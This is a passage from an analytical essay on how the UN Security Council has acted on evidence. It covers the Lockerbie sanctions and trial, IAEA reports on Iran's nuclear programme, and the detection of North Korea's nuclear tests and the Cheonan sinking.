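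Britain's point about impartiality is hard to answer if the only choice is between a Libyan court and no trial, but it is weaker if the trial could be held in a neutral country. In January 1992 Hannay dismissed an international tribunal as impractical because no such court had criminal jurisdiction over the case. That was true at the time, but governments can create a new court or have an existing one sit in another country.

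Once the Council adopted resolution 748, Article 103 prevented Libya from relying on the treaty to refuse to surrender the suspects. In April the International Court of Justice declined to order interim protection for Libya's treaty rights.

### From more sanctions to a trial

Libya did not hand over the suspects, and on 11 November 1993 the Council adopted resolution 883 by eleven votes to none, with China, Djibouti, Morocco and Pakistan abstaining. The Council again found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions and to answer the requests threatened the peace. The resolution froze Libyan government funds abroad, banned the sale of certain equipment for refining and exporting oil, and tightened the aviation measures, but Libya could still sell oil and spend the proceeds.

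In Resolution 883, the Council also offered to suspend the sanctions if the Secretary-General reported that the two suspects had appeared before a British or American court and that Libya had satisfied the French judges investigating the UTA bombing. These conditions were clearer than a demand to renounce terrorism, but Libya still refused to send the men to either country.

Support for the sanctions weakened in Africa. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. That August the two governments proposed a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands, and the Council endorsed the plan in resolution 1192. The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions the same day. Getting the men into court had taken seven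 years from resolution 748, and the two governments had dropped their demand for a trial in Scotland or the United States.

### What the trial established

The Scottish judges sat without a jury at Camp Zeist, a former air base. They accepted that the bomb had started its journey in Malta, but said that the lack of any explanation of how it got onto the aircraft there was a major difficulty for the prosecution. El-Talhi had raised this weakness before the Council nine years earlier. The judges convicted al-Megrahi on the evidence as a whole, including a Maltese shopkeeper's testimony about the clothes packed around the bomb.

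Much of the case against Fhimah, whom the judges acquitted, had come from Abdul Majid Giaka, a Libyan intelligence employee who had been a CIA informant. The judges could not believe most of his testimony. Giaka had spoken to American investigators in 1991, before the indictment. This means that the court, after hearing both sides, rejected some of the evidence behind the charges on which the Council had acted.

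The outcome supports the Council's decision only in part. Al-Megrahi was convicted, which makes it harder to call the sanctions baseless. But every member state had spent seven years pressing Libya to surrender a second man, whom the judges acquitted. A defender of the sanctions can say that their purpose was to get both men tried, and that an acquittal shows the trial was fair. This argument justifies the demand for surrender better than it does the demand for compensation before trial.

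In March 1999, a French court convicted six Libyans of the UTA bombing, but it tried them in their absence, so none of them was there to challenge the evidence.

### Libya's letter and the later appeals

In August 2003 Libya wrote to the Council that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials", which closely matched the wording of the 1991 demand. Libya agreed to pay up to 10 million dollars to the family of each Lockerbie victim, in instalments tied partly to the lifting of sanctions. The Council ended the sanctions on 12 September 2003 in resolution 1506, with thirteen votes in favour and abstentions from France and the United States.

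The letter is poor evidence that Libya ordered the bombing. Its wording stops short of admitting that the government did so. Libya also had a strong financial reason to send it, and an admission made under sanctions can do little to confirm the suspicion that led to them. In 2004 the Libyan prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, told the BBC that his country had paid to buy peace, although his government quickly disowned the remark. Four years later Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's leader, said that Libya had written the letter to get rid of the sanctions.

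Al-Megrahi lost his first appeal in 2002. In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that examines possible miscarriages of justice, sent his case back to the appeal court. He dropped the appeal in 2009, shortly before the Scottish government released him because he was dying of cancer. He died in Libya in 2012. The commission referred the case again in 2020 at his family's request, and in January 2021 five judges upheld the conviction.

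The American case continued against a third Libyan, Abu Agila Masud, whom prosecutors accuse of building the bomb. They announced the charges in December 2020, and he pleaded not guilty in Washington in February 2023 after arriving in American custody. Prosecutors rely on a confession he allegedly made in a Libyan prison in 2012. According to them, he said that he worked with both al-Megrahi and Fhimah and that Gaddafi thanked him afterwards. His lawyers asked the court to exclude the confession, arguing that his captors forced him to make it. The court postponed the trial from May 2025 to 2026. The confession would connect the bombing to Libya's leadership more directly than the Scottish verdict did, so the dispute over how interrogators obtained it also affects the evidence against that leadership.

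### The same demand to Sudan and the Taliban

The Council used similar wording against Sudan in 1996. Gunmen had tried to kill the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia in June 1995, and Ethiopia accused Sudan of sheltering three suspects. In resolution 1044 of January 1996, the Council called on Sudan to extradite them. Three months later, in resolution 1054, it found that Sudan's failure to comply was a threat to the peace, and ordered states to reduce Sudan's diplomatic staff and restrict travel by its officials. China and Russia abstained.

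Sudan said it could not find the men. Libya had admitted that its suspects were in the country, so nobody had to prove that it was able to surrender them. The Council's case against Sudan depended on a disputed fact, the suspects' whereabouts, despite the wording about non-compliance. The Council later approved a ban on Sudanese aircraft but never brought it into force. It lifted the diplomatic sanctions in September 2001, although Sudan had not handed over the suspects.

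In October 1999 the Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had indicted for the August 1998 bombings of two United States embassies in East Africa. That month, in resolution 1267, the Council unanimously demanded that the Taliban surrender him to a country where he faced charges, or to one that would send him there. The Council found that the Taliban's failure to meet an earlier demand to stop sheltering terrorists and help bring those under indictment to justice was a threat to the peace.

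From 14 November 1999, states had to ground Taliban aircraft and freeze Taliban funds. The Taliban did not deny that bin Laden was in Afghanistan, but they asked for proof of his guilt and never handed him over. In May 2001, a New York jury convicted four other men of the embassy bombings, but no court ever tried bin Laden.

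## Acting on inspectors' reports: Iran's nuclear programme

In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions over the next four years. In the Libyan case, Council members had relied on investigations whose files they had not examined, but on Iran they had more than three years of reports from the IAEA, whose inspectors had visited the plants, taken samples and gone through the records. The reports established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but not that it was building a bomb.

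### What the inspectors check

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), all but five member states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state that makes this promise also makes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify that none of it goes into weapons. The inspectors weigh material, audit accounts, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that show what a plant has processed.

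Enrichment is hard to police because it has both civilian and military uses. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and a weapon typically needs about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce either. The NPT does not forbid states from enriching uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards.

The IAEA may report a finding of non-compliance, meaning that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, for instance by importing uranium without declaring it. It may also report that it cannot yet conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In that case the inspectors do not know enough, which can happen even if the state has done nothing wrong. The IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities only if the state applies the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors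 more information and wider access, and even then reaching that conclusion may take years.

Spies and Burroughs (2006), writing for the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, counted 40 other states about which the IAEA could not draw that conclusion in 2006, including Canada, the Czech Republic and South Africa. The IAEA warned that the lack of a conclusion did not imply suspicion.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states vote on whether the reported facts amount to non-compliance. If the Board finds that they do, it calls on the state to correct it and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under Article III.B.4, the IAEA must also notify the Security Council if its work raises questions within the Council's competence.

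### From hidden work to a referral

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two sites under construction, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. After inspections, the IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had failed for years to declare imported uranium, enrichment tests and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. The agency had no evidence that this work was part of a weapons programme, but said that because of Iran's pattern of concealment, it would need time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful.

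That month Iran agreed to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, writes that Iran broke the terms intermittently until the parties made a more specific agreement in November 2004. On 10 August 2005 Iran removed the IAEA's seals from its conversion plant at Esfahan, which makes the gas that centrifuges enrich.

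The next day the Board called on Iran to restore the full suspension, but Iran did not. In its resolution of 24 September, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), the Board found that Iran's past failures constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It separately found that the history of concealment and the resulting "absence of confidence" raised questions for the Security Council. The Board mentioned the inspectors' inability to rule out undeclared activities only in the preamble, as background. There it also noted good progress in correcting the breaches and said it was uncertain of Iran's motives.

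The Board usually works by consensus, but this time it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). It also put off its report to the Council, saying it would decide the timing and content later.

The breaches behind the finding had been on record for almost two years. By 2005, however, Iran had restarted work at Esfahan, which the Board itself had described as subject only to a voluntary suspension. The threat of a referral therefore gave the European negotiators leverage, as Iran complained. The breaches were real, but the restart and this leverage explain why the Board acted on them in 2005 rather than in 2003.

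On 4 February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment research, the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report the case to the Council. The resolution asked for no immediate action, and the German broadcaster DW reported that it put off any UN measures for at least a month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, IAEA deputy director Olli Heinonen had reported specific evidence of possible weapons work four days before the vote. The evidence included a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape suited to bomb cores, and information about explosives tests and the design of a missile's re-entry vehicle. Some of this information came from member states' intelligence services, so the inspectors' file already contained claims they had not been able to verify.

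The United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) gave the Council every IAEA report and resolution on Iran's safeguards agreement. Members could see what the inspectors had measured, where they were relying on Iran's word and what they did not know.

### Resolution 1696 and the order to suspend

The Council first asked Iran to suspend enrichment in a non-binding presidential statement of 29 March 2006. In June the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran trade, civilian reactors and fuel guarantees if it suspended enrichment and negotiated. Iran promised an answer by 22 August, but the Council adopted resolution 1696 on 31 July, by fourteen votes to one.

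In the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. (Reprocessing separates plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used fuel.) It acted under Article 40, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". It gave Iran a month and announced that it would adopt sanctions under Article 41 if Iran did not comply. Qatar voted against the resolution because it saw no harm in waiting a few more days while war was under way in Lebanon.

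The meeting lasted 69 minutes. Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, had asked to speak before the vote, but the Council heard him only afterwards. He complained that it had refused the same request in March.

Members who voted for the resolution gave different accounts of the danger, and only the American account required the Council to believe that a weapons programme was under way. John Bolton, the American ambassador, said that Iran was still pursuing nuclear weapons and that this was a direct threat to international peace. The British representative made the narrower claim that concealment had raised pressing questions and that further enrichment would teach Iran how to make bomb material. Vitaly Churkin of Russia called the suspension an interim measure while the IAEA resolved its questions.

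### From a demand to sanctions

At the end of August the IAEA reported that Iran was still enriching uranium, which Iran did not deny. The Council could now respond to open defiance of its own demand, as it had when Libya refused to surrender its suspects, and inspectors had confirmed the facts. On 23 December it unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions. This was just under eleven months after the Board's referral and more than four years after the opposition group's revelations.

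| Decision | Date | For–against–abstaining | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Finding of non-compliance |
| IAEA Board | 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Report to the Security Council |
| Resolution 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demand to suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month |
| Resolution 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Ban on sensitive nuclear and missile trade; asset freezes |
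| Resolution 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| Resolution 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Wider trade limits; travel bans |
| Resolution 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; limits on finance and shipping |

Resolution 1737 extended the demand to Iran's heavy-water projects, which could have led to a reactor well suited to producing plutonium. It also named ten organisations and twelve people whose assets states had to freeze. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records that the Council asked for a new IAEA report within 60 days and promised to lift the measures if Iran suspended the work.

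Support for sanctions in the Council had weakened by 2010. In September 2009 Iran had disclosed a second enrichment plant, under construction near Qom, which strengthened the suspicion that it was still hiding facilities. But in May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to sign the Tehran Declaration, agreeing to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for research reactor fuel. Three weeks later, Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929, and Lebanon abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), the three countries argued that the declaration could boost diplomacy and that sanctions represented a failure of diplomacy.

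Iran did not comply with most of the demands in these resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Instead, it accepted restrictions through negotiation, first in an interim deal in November 2013 and then in the nuclear agreement of July 2015, which allowed it to keep enriching within limits. In summer 2005, Iran had proposed a limited operation at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. The 2015 agreement was therefore closer to that offer than to the halt the Council had demanded for nine years.

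### The missing finding

None of these resolutions contains an express determination under Article 39. In the preamble of resolution 1696, the Council was "concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme" and "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation", where "determined" means resolved and does not signal a finding of fact. In resolutions 1737 and 1929, the Council repeated its concern about proliferation risks and acted under Article 41, again without finding a threat to the peace. The omission was deliberate, since the Council expressly found such a threat after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, between resolutions 1696 and 1737.

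Spies and Burroughs trace the omission to the negotiations. A draft of May 2006 had cited Article 39, and earlier versions had referred to the threat from Iran's programme. Russia reportedly wanted the reference to Article 39 removed because a finding might later help someone justify using force. The worry was reasonable, because the United States and Britain had relied on old Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003. Tanzania's ambassador said he had supported resolution 1696 essentially because it ruled out force. The vaguer wording may therefore have made it easier for members to agree.

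Lawyers disagree about what the omission means. Reed, then a junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the Council determined a threat by adopting the resolution. Bolton took a similar view six days before the vote, when he told reporters that a resolution needs no magic formula to be binding. Spies and Burroughs mention, without adopting, a second theory that Article 25 lets the Council bind states even when it has found no threat. They also suggest that the Council may have been developing a new way to respond to breaches of disarmament rules that do not amount to threats.

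Iran argued that the Council had no power to act because Iran's programme threatened nobody. Its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, repeated this in 2007, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). In a reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice* (2014), Tyler Cullis wrote that measures without a determination are arguably ultra vires (beyond the Council's legal powers).

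The Charter's wording gives Iran a better argument against the sanctions than against the original demand. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat exists and then decides on measures under Articles 41 and 42. Article 40 describes what the Council may do before it decides on such measures, so a provisional order can more plausibly come before the determination. The most natural defence of resolution 1737 is that the fifteen members who imposed sanctions under Chapter VII must have accepted that a threat existed. The Council had also described the spread of nuclear weapons in general as a threat in resolution 1540, in 2004.

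Neither point identifies the threat from Iran. It could have been a secret bomb programme, as Bolton believed, Iran's ability to build a bomb later, its defiance of the Council, or the chance that another state would attack it first. Each of these would need different evidence. Inspectors had plenty of evidence of Iran's ability to build a bomb later and its defiance of the Council, but much less of a secret bomb programme. The wording allowed members to vote together without choosing which threat they meant, and a later reviewer could not tell which claim the evidence had to support.

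### A precaution that went beyond the treaty

Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to stop enriching uranium. Reed, who defended the resolution, conceded that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's Statute allowed the IAEA to demand suspension. The Board's resolution of September 2005 called suspension a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure". An IAEA report of April 2006, which Spies and Burroughs quote, described such measures and safeguards obligations as "different, distinct and not interchangeable".

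They also doubt that the Board had "required" suspension, as the Council claimed in resolution 1696. In February 2006 the Board had only deemed suspension "necessary", and the same text called confidence-building measures voluntary. But it also told the Director General to inform the Council that the steps were required of Iran, though the Board probably had no power to require them. The Council then made them binding.

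Zarif (2006), in *Letter dated 23 December 2006 from the Permanent Representative*, presented this as a plan. He quoted a letter from a senior British diplomat, published in the press that March. The letter suggested that the Council make suspension mandatory so that Iran could no longer argue it was voluntary. If the quotation is accurate, at least one sponsor saw that Iran was right about the existing law and set out to change it.

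Article 25 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to require Iran to suspend enrichment without proof that it breached the NPT. MERIP's *International Law and the Iran Impasse* (2012) likewise concludes that the duty came from the Council's authority under the Charter, not from a breach of the NPT. Reed adds that Article 103 of the Charter overrides Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT. This argument is unnecessary because Article 103 resolves conflicts between obligations, and the NPT does not oblige any state to enrich uranium, so Iran could have obeyed both the Council and the treaty.

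Iran's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. Zarif told the Council that, as with Iran, IAEA inspectors could not yet rule out undeclared activities in 45 other countries, including 14 in Europe. Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol and had just opened a commercial enrichment plant. The reply is that Iran had concealed work for many years and the IAEA Board had found it in breach, so the same uncertainty was more worrying in its case. But this reply relies on the Board's finding, and the IAEA was also reporting that Iran had corrected many of those breaches.

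Spies and Burroughs argued that there was no threat to justify an order, because Iran was years from making enough material for one bomb. Britain answered that know-how is permanent. Engineers keep what they learn from running a centrifuge even after inspectors seal it. If the Council had waited for proof of a weapon, suspension would have achieved much less. This is a good reason to act early, but it applies to every country that learns to enrich uranium, so it cannot by itself explain why the Council singled out Iran.

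A short suspension would have done Iran limited harm, since Iran had already kept one in place for nearly two years, but this one might not have been short. Russia expected it to last until the IAEA had resolved its questions, which could take many years for a country with Iran's history. A precaution that ends only when inspectors prove a negative can become a permanent ban. Zarif said that the Europeans really wanted to "prolong and perpetuate" the suspension, and pointed out that in August 2005 they had asked Iran for a binding commitment to give up fuel production.

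### What the IAEA concluded in 2015

The 2015 nuclear agreement required Iran to answer the IAEA's questions about past weapons work. The IAEA's final assessment, published that December, concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. It found that these activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it.

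The suspicions of 2006 were therefore well founded about Iran's past. Zarif had assured the Council that nuclear weapons had no place in Iran's military doctrine, yet an organised effort to study them had ended less than three years earlier. Because that effort had ended, the assessment gives little support to Bolton's claim that Iran was still pursuing a bomb in July 2006. American intelligence agencies similarly judged in late 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. The Council imposed two more rounds of sanctions after that.

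A supporter of the sanctions can reply that the Council never formally accused Iran of running a weapons programme. It cited proliferation risks and unanswered questions, and both were real. On this view, the cautious wording of the resolutions proved more accurate than the speeches about Iran's programme.

The assessment had weaknesses. It drew partly on intelligence from member states, and Iran had rebuilt parts of Parchin, a military site, before inspectors could take samples there. The Board still voted unanimously to close the matter. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had removed a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at undeclared locations.

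### What inspectors can learn about intent

Inspectors are best at establishing physical facts. They can measure how much uranium a plant has enriched and to what level, and check whether centrifuges are running despite an order to stop. Uranium particles on a building's wall can disprove a government's claim that it never handled uranium there. Such evidence established Iran's reporting failures and its refusal to suspend enrichment more firmly than a vote or an accusation could have.

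None of this evidence shows what a government plans to do. A government may stockpile uranium enriched to 4% because it wants reactor fuel, a bomb, or the option of building one later. The November 2003 report could show that Iran had hidden its purchases, but Iran said it hid them because Western governments would otherwise have blocked the supply. Safeguards also deal mainly with nuclear material, but engineers can design a detonator or a warhead without any. In 2005 the IAEA acknowledged that its legal authority to investigate possible weapons work was "limited".

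Governments fill this gap with intelligence. Zarif ridiculed the result by listing American forecasts of an Iranian bomb, whose predicted date had moved from 2000 to 2015. This was partly unfair, because the CIA's director had said in 1992 only that Iran was unlikely to succeed before 2000. Zarif's letter also quotes a more careful warning from Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, that much of what people said about Iran was an "assessment of intentions" and that such conclusions could make the difference between war and peace.

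Iranian officials inferred too much from the same uncertainty. Mohammad Saeedi, deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called resolution 1737 legally void because the IAEA had reported no diversion, according to IRNA's *Iranian official*. But that report could reassure only about the material inspectors knew of. They could not give the same assurance about any other material, which is why the Board had asked Iran for more access.

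### The second finding and the wars of 2025 and 2026

The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above what power reactors need and technically close to weapons grade. A new IAEA report concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

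On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance for the second time. It found that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Much of that activity dated from the period covered by the 2015 assessment. As in 2005, the Board did not immediately report the matter to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists the next day, saying that Iran was close to building a bomb. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow (the site near Qom) and facilities at Esfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The Board's finding gave no state the right to use force, which the Charter allows only with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said during the fighting that his inspectors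 had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. In March the head of American intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one.

The Council held emergency meetings in June but adopted no resolution on the strikes. That September, snapback restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Meanwhile, Iran restricted the inspectors' access, so they could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60% was or how much had survived. The attacks had damaged the plants but also interrupted inspections, the most reliable source of evidence about what remained.

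A wider war began in February 2026. Al-Jbori writes that the Council met repeatedly and reached different outcomes at different stages, but made no determination on the opening strikes. In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which carries roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. The agreement broke down within weeks, and by late July Iran was again restricting passage and the United States had reimposed a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Both the agreement and its collapse took place outside any Security Council framework.

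## Acting on a detected event: North Korea's nuclear tests

On 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea announced its first nuclear test, the Security Council expressly found a threat to the peace and imposed binding sanctions. Its responses were much milder in 1993, when inspectors' samples contradicted what North Korea had declared about its plutonium, and in 2010, when investigators blamed the country for sinking a South Korean warship. The accused state and the permanent members were the same each time, which makes it easier to judge how much the evidence affected the outcome.

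### The plutonium samples of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, which included some plutonium. It said it had separated all the plutonium in a single run in 1990, using fuel from the small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from the process. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and one isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium indicates when the plutonium was separated. Plutonium and waste from a single run should give matching histories. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors found from July 1992 that the plutonium and waste did not match each other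 and that neither fitted North Korea's account.

The samples were good evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. The agency said it might be "grams or kilograms". A bomb needs several kilograms, so the missing plutonium may or may not have been enough for one.

To narrow the range, the IAEA asked to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Its officials had briefly seen one of them, a one-storey building under military control, in September 1992, and later learned that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the agency was using information from a third party, including American satellite photographs. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubts. The inspectors had used intelligence to choose the sites, but their own measurements gave them independent grounds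 for an inspection.

On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Board cited North Korea's refusal of access as the breach. North Korea did not deny the refusal, so the Board did not have to prove that hidden plutonium existed. The Board also said that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

The Council also faced a deadline, because on 12 March North Korea had given three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. On 11 May the Council adopted resolution 825 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its safeguards agreement, but it made no determination and imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States. It froze the reactor and the separation plant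 under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, and the freeze lasted about eight years. The IAEA never got the access it needed to find out how much plutonium was missing.

### What the instruments detected in October 2006

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a nuclear weapon. Three days later the Council warned in a presidential statement that a test would be a clear threat to international peace and security. Because its members had already agreed on this, after 9 October they only had to decide whether a test had happened.

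Seismometers gave the first evidence. Seismologists can usually tell an underground explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards on the rock and produces mainly compression waves, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault and produces stronger shear waves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide monitoring network for a treaty that is not yet in force. More than twenty of its seismic stations, including one in South America, detected the 2006 explosion, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation). Governments received an automatic analysis in less than two hours and a detailed one on 11 October.

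Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. The Washington Times (2006) reported that American intelligence agencies at first thought North Korea's 2006 explosion was not nuclear, because the signal, at about magnitude 4, was weaker than they expected. "You can get that kind of seismic reading from high explosives," one official said. A government could in principle fake a small nuclear test by filling a tunnel with conventional explosives.

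Only radioactive traces can settle whether a blast was nuclear. A blast that breaks through to the surface throws out particles that can reveal information about the bomb's design. If the rock contains the blast, gases such as xenon-133 may still seep out through cracks. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* points out that xenon-133 can also come from a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, so analysts have to rule out that source. Half of the gas also decays within about five days.

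The first air samples gave conflicting results. An American aircraft found nothing on Tuesday 10 October, but a sample taken the next day contained radioactive debris. China and Japan had found no trace in their own samples. The evening before the Council voted, an American official told the Associated Press that intelligence officials put the probability of a nuclear explosion at 80%. Another official thought the device had probably fizzled.

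A probability of 80% would meet the standard of proof in a civil court but not in a criminal one. On 16 October, two days after the vote, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, confirmed that the explosion had been nuclear, with a yield of less than one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

The international network took longer still. Its particle-sampling stations in Japan and Alaska found nothing, and only ten of the forty planned noble gas stations were running. On 21 and 25 October the station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, recorded raised levels of xenon-133. By 21 October about four-fifths of any xenon-133 released on the day of the test had decayed. CTBTO scientists traced the winds backwards, excluded other known sources nearer the station and concluded that a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in Korea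 was the most realistic explanation. The Council had acted a week before the first of these readings.

### How resolution 1718 dealt with the doubt

The Council adopted resolution 1718 unanimously in a 43-minute meeting. Its members expressed the gravest concern at North Korea's "claim" to have tested a weapon, and identified the threat as the tension that the claimed test had caused in the region and beyond. That tension was real whether the device had worked, fizzled or been a fake.

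North Korea did not dispute the facts, and had itself announced the test. Its ambassador instead called the resolution "gangster-like" and accused the Council of double standards, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006). But the announcement was weaker evidence than an ordinary confession, because North Korea wanted the world to believe it had a bomb and had a reason to exaggerate. The instruments were therefore useful for checking its claim.

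The resolution banned the supply of heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods to North Korea, froze assets linked to its weapons programmes and imposed travel bans. It was the first resolution on North Korea to invoke Chapter VII expressly, as the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* notes. To win over China and Russia, the United States gave up a complete arms embargo and accepted that any further measures would need a new resolution. China voted in favour but objected to the inspection of cargo to and from North Korea.

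### The sinking of the Cheonan

The South Korean warship Cheonan sank in the Yellow Sea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. Nobody claimed responsibility. Investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Sweden concluded that a torpedo of North Korean origin had hit the ship, according to The Washington Times (2010).

The investigators' first evidence was the wreck, whose hull had bent upwards and showed no sign of an explosion inside. This suggested a blast in the water below, which creates a gas bubble that can break a ship in two as it expands and collapses. A trawler searching the seabed then brought up a propeller and motor parts, which the investigators matched to drawings of a torpedo that North Korea had offered for export. To work out who had fired it, they relied partly on intelligence that North Korean submarines had left port a few days before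 the sinking.

The evidence became less certain at each stage. The damage pointed strongly to an underwater explosion. The recovered parts linked it to North Korea only if they came from the weapon that sank the ship, and some critics in South Korea disputed that they did. Nobody had tracked a submarine to the scene. South Korea also led the inquiry into an attack on its own navy and refused North Korea's request to send inspectors. Russia sent experts to examine the evidence but never published their conclusions.

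On 9 July the Council responded with a non-binding presidential statement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship 'Cheonan'* (2010). The Council condemned the attack and expressed deep concern "in view of" the investigators' findings. It took note of North Korea's denial and called for measures against "those responsible" without naming them. It used the verb "determines", but for a finding that the incident "endangers peace and security", and it did not mention Chapter VII.

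*Security Council Draft Statement Condemns Sinking of S. Korean Vessel, Skirts Blame* (Lynch, 2010) reports that Chinese pressure kept North Korea's responsibility out of the statement. Both sides could then present the statement as favorable to them. The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* called it an endorsement of the findings against North Korea, and North Korea's ambassador called it a diplomatic victory.

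### How much depended on evidence

The events of 2006 suggest that these differences in the Council's firmness did not depend mainly on how clear the facts were. In July 2006 North Korea launched several ballistic missiles, and nobody doubted that they had flown. The Council condemned the launches in resolution 1695, but the sponsors dropped a reference to Chapter VII to avoid a Chinese veto. In October China accepted Chapter VII, although its own air samples had found no sign of a nuclear explosion.

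A nuclear test was more serious than a missile launch, and North Korea carried it out three days after the Council told it not to. China's ambassador complained that North Korea had acted "flagrantly" and in disregard of common opposition. The seriousness of the test and North Korea's defiance therefore explain China's change of position better than stronger proof does. North Korea's announcement of the test also contributed, because it meant China could not treat the facts as disputed, whereas it later could after the Cheonan sank.

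Disputing an accusation does not always protect the accused. Libya denied the Lockerbie charges, but the Council still imposed sanctions because no permanent member was prepared to veto them. North Korea borders both China and Russia, and China in particular feared that pressure might cause a war or the government's collapse.

The Council's responses to the later tests are a better comparison, because each test was a detected nuclear explosion that North Korea had announced. The Council adopted all six resolutions unanimously.

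| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days between them | Main new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | First sanctions |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Tighter financial restrictions |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports |
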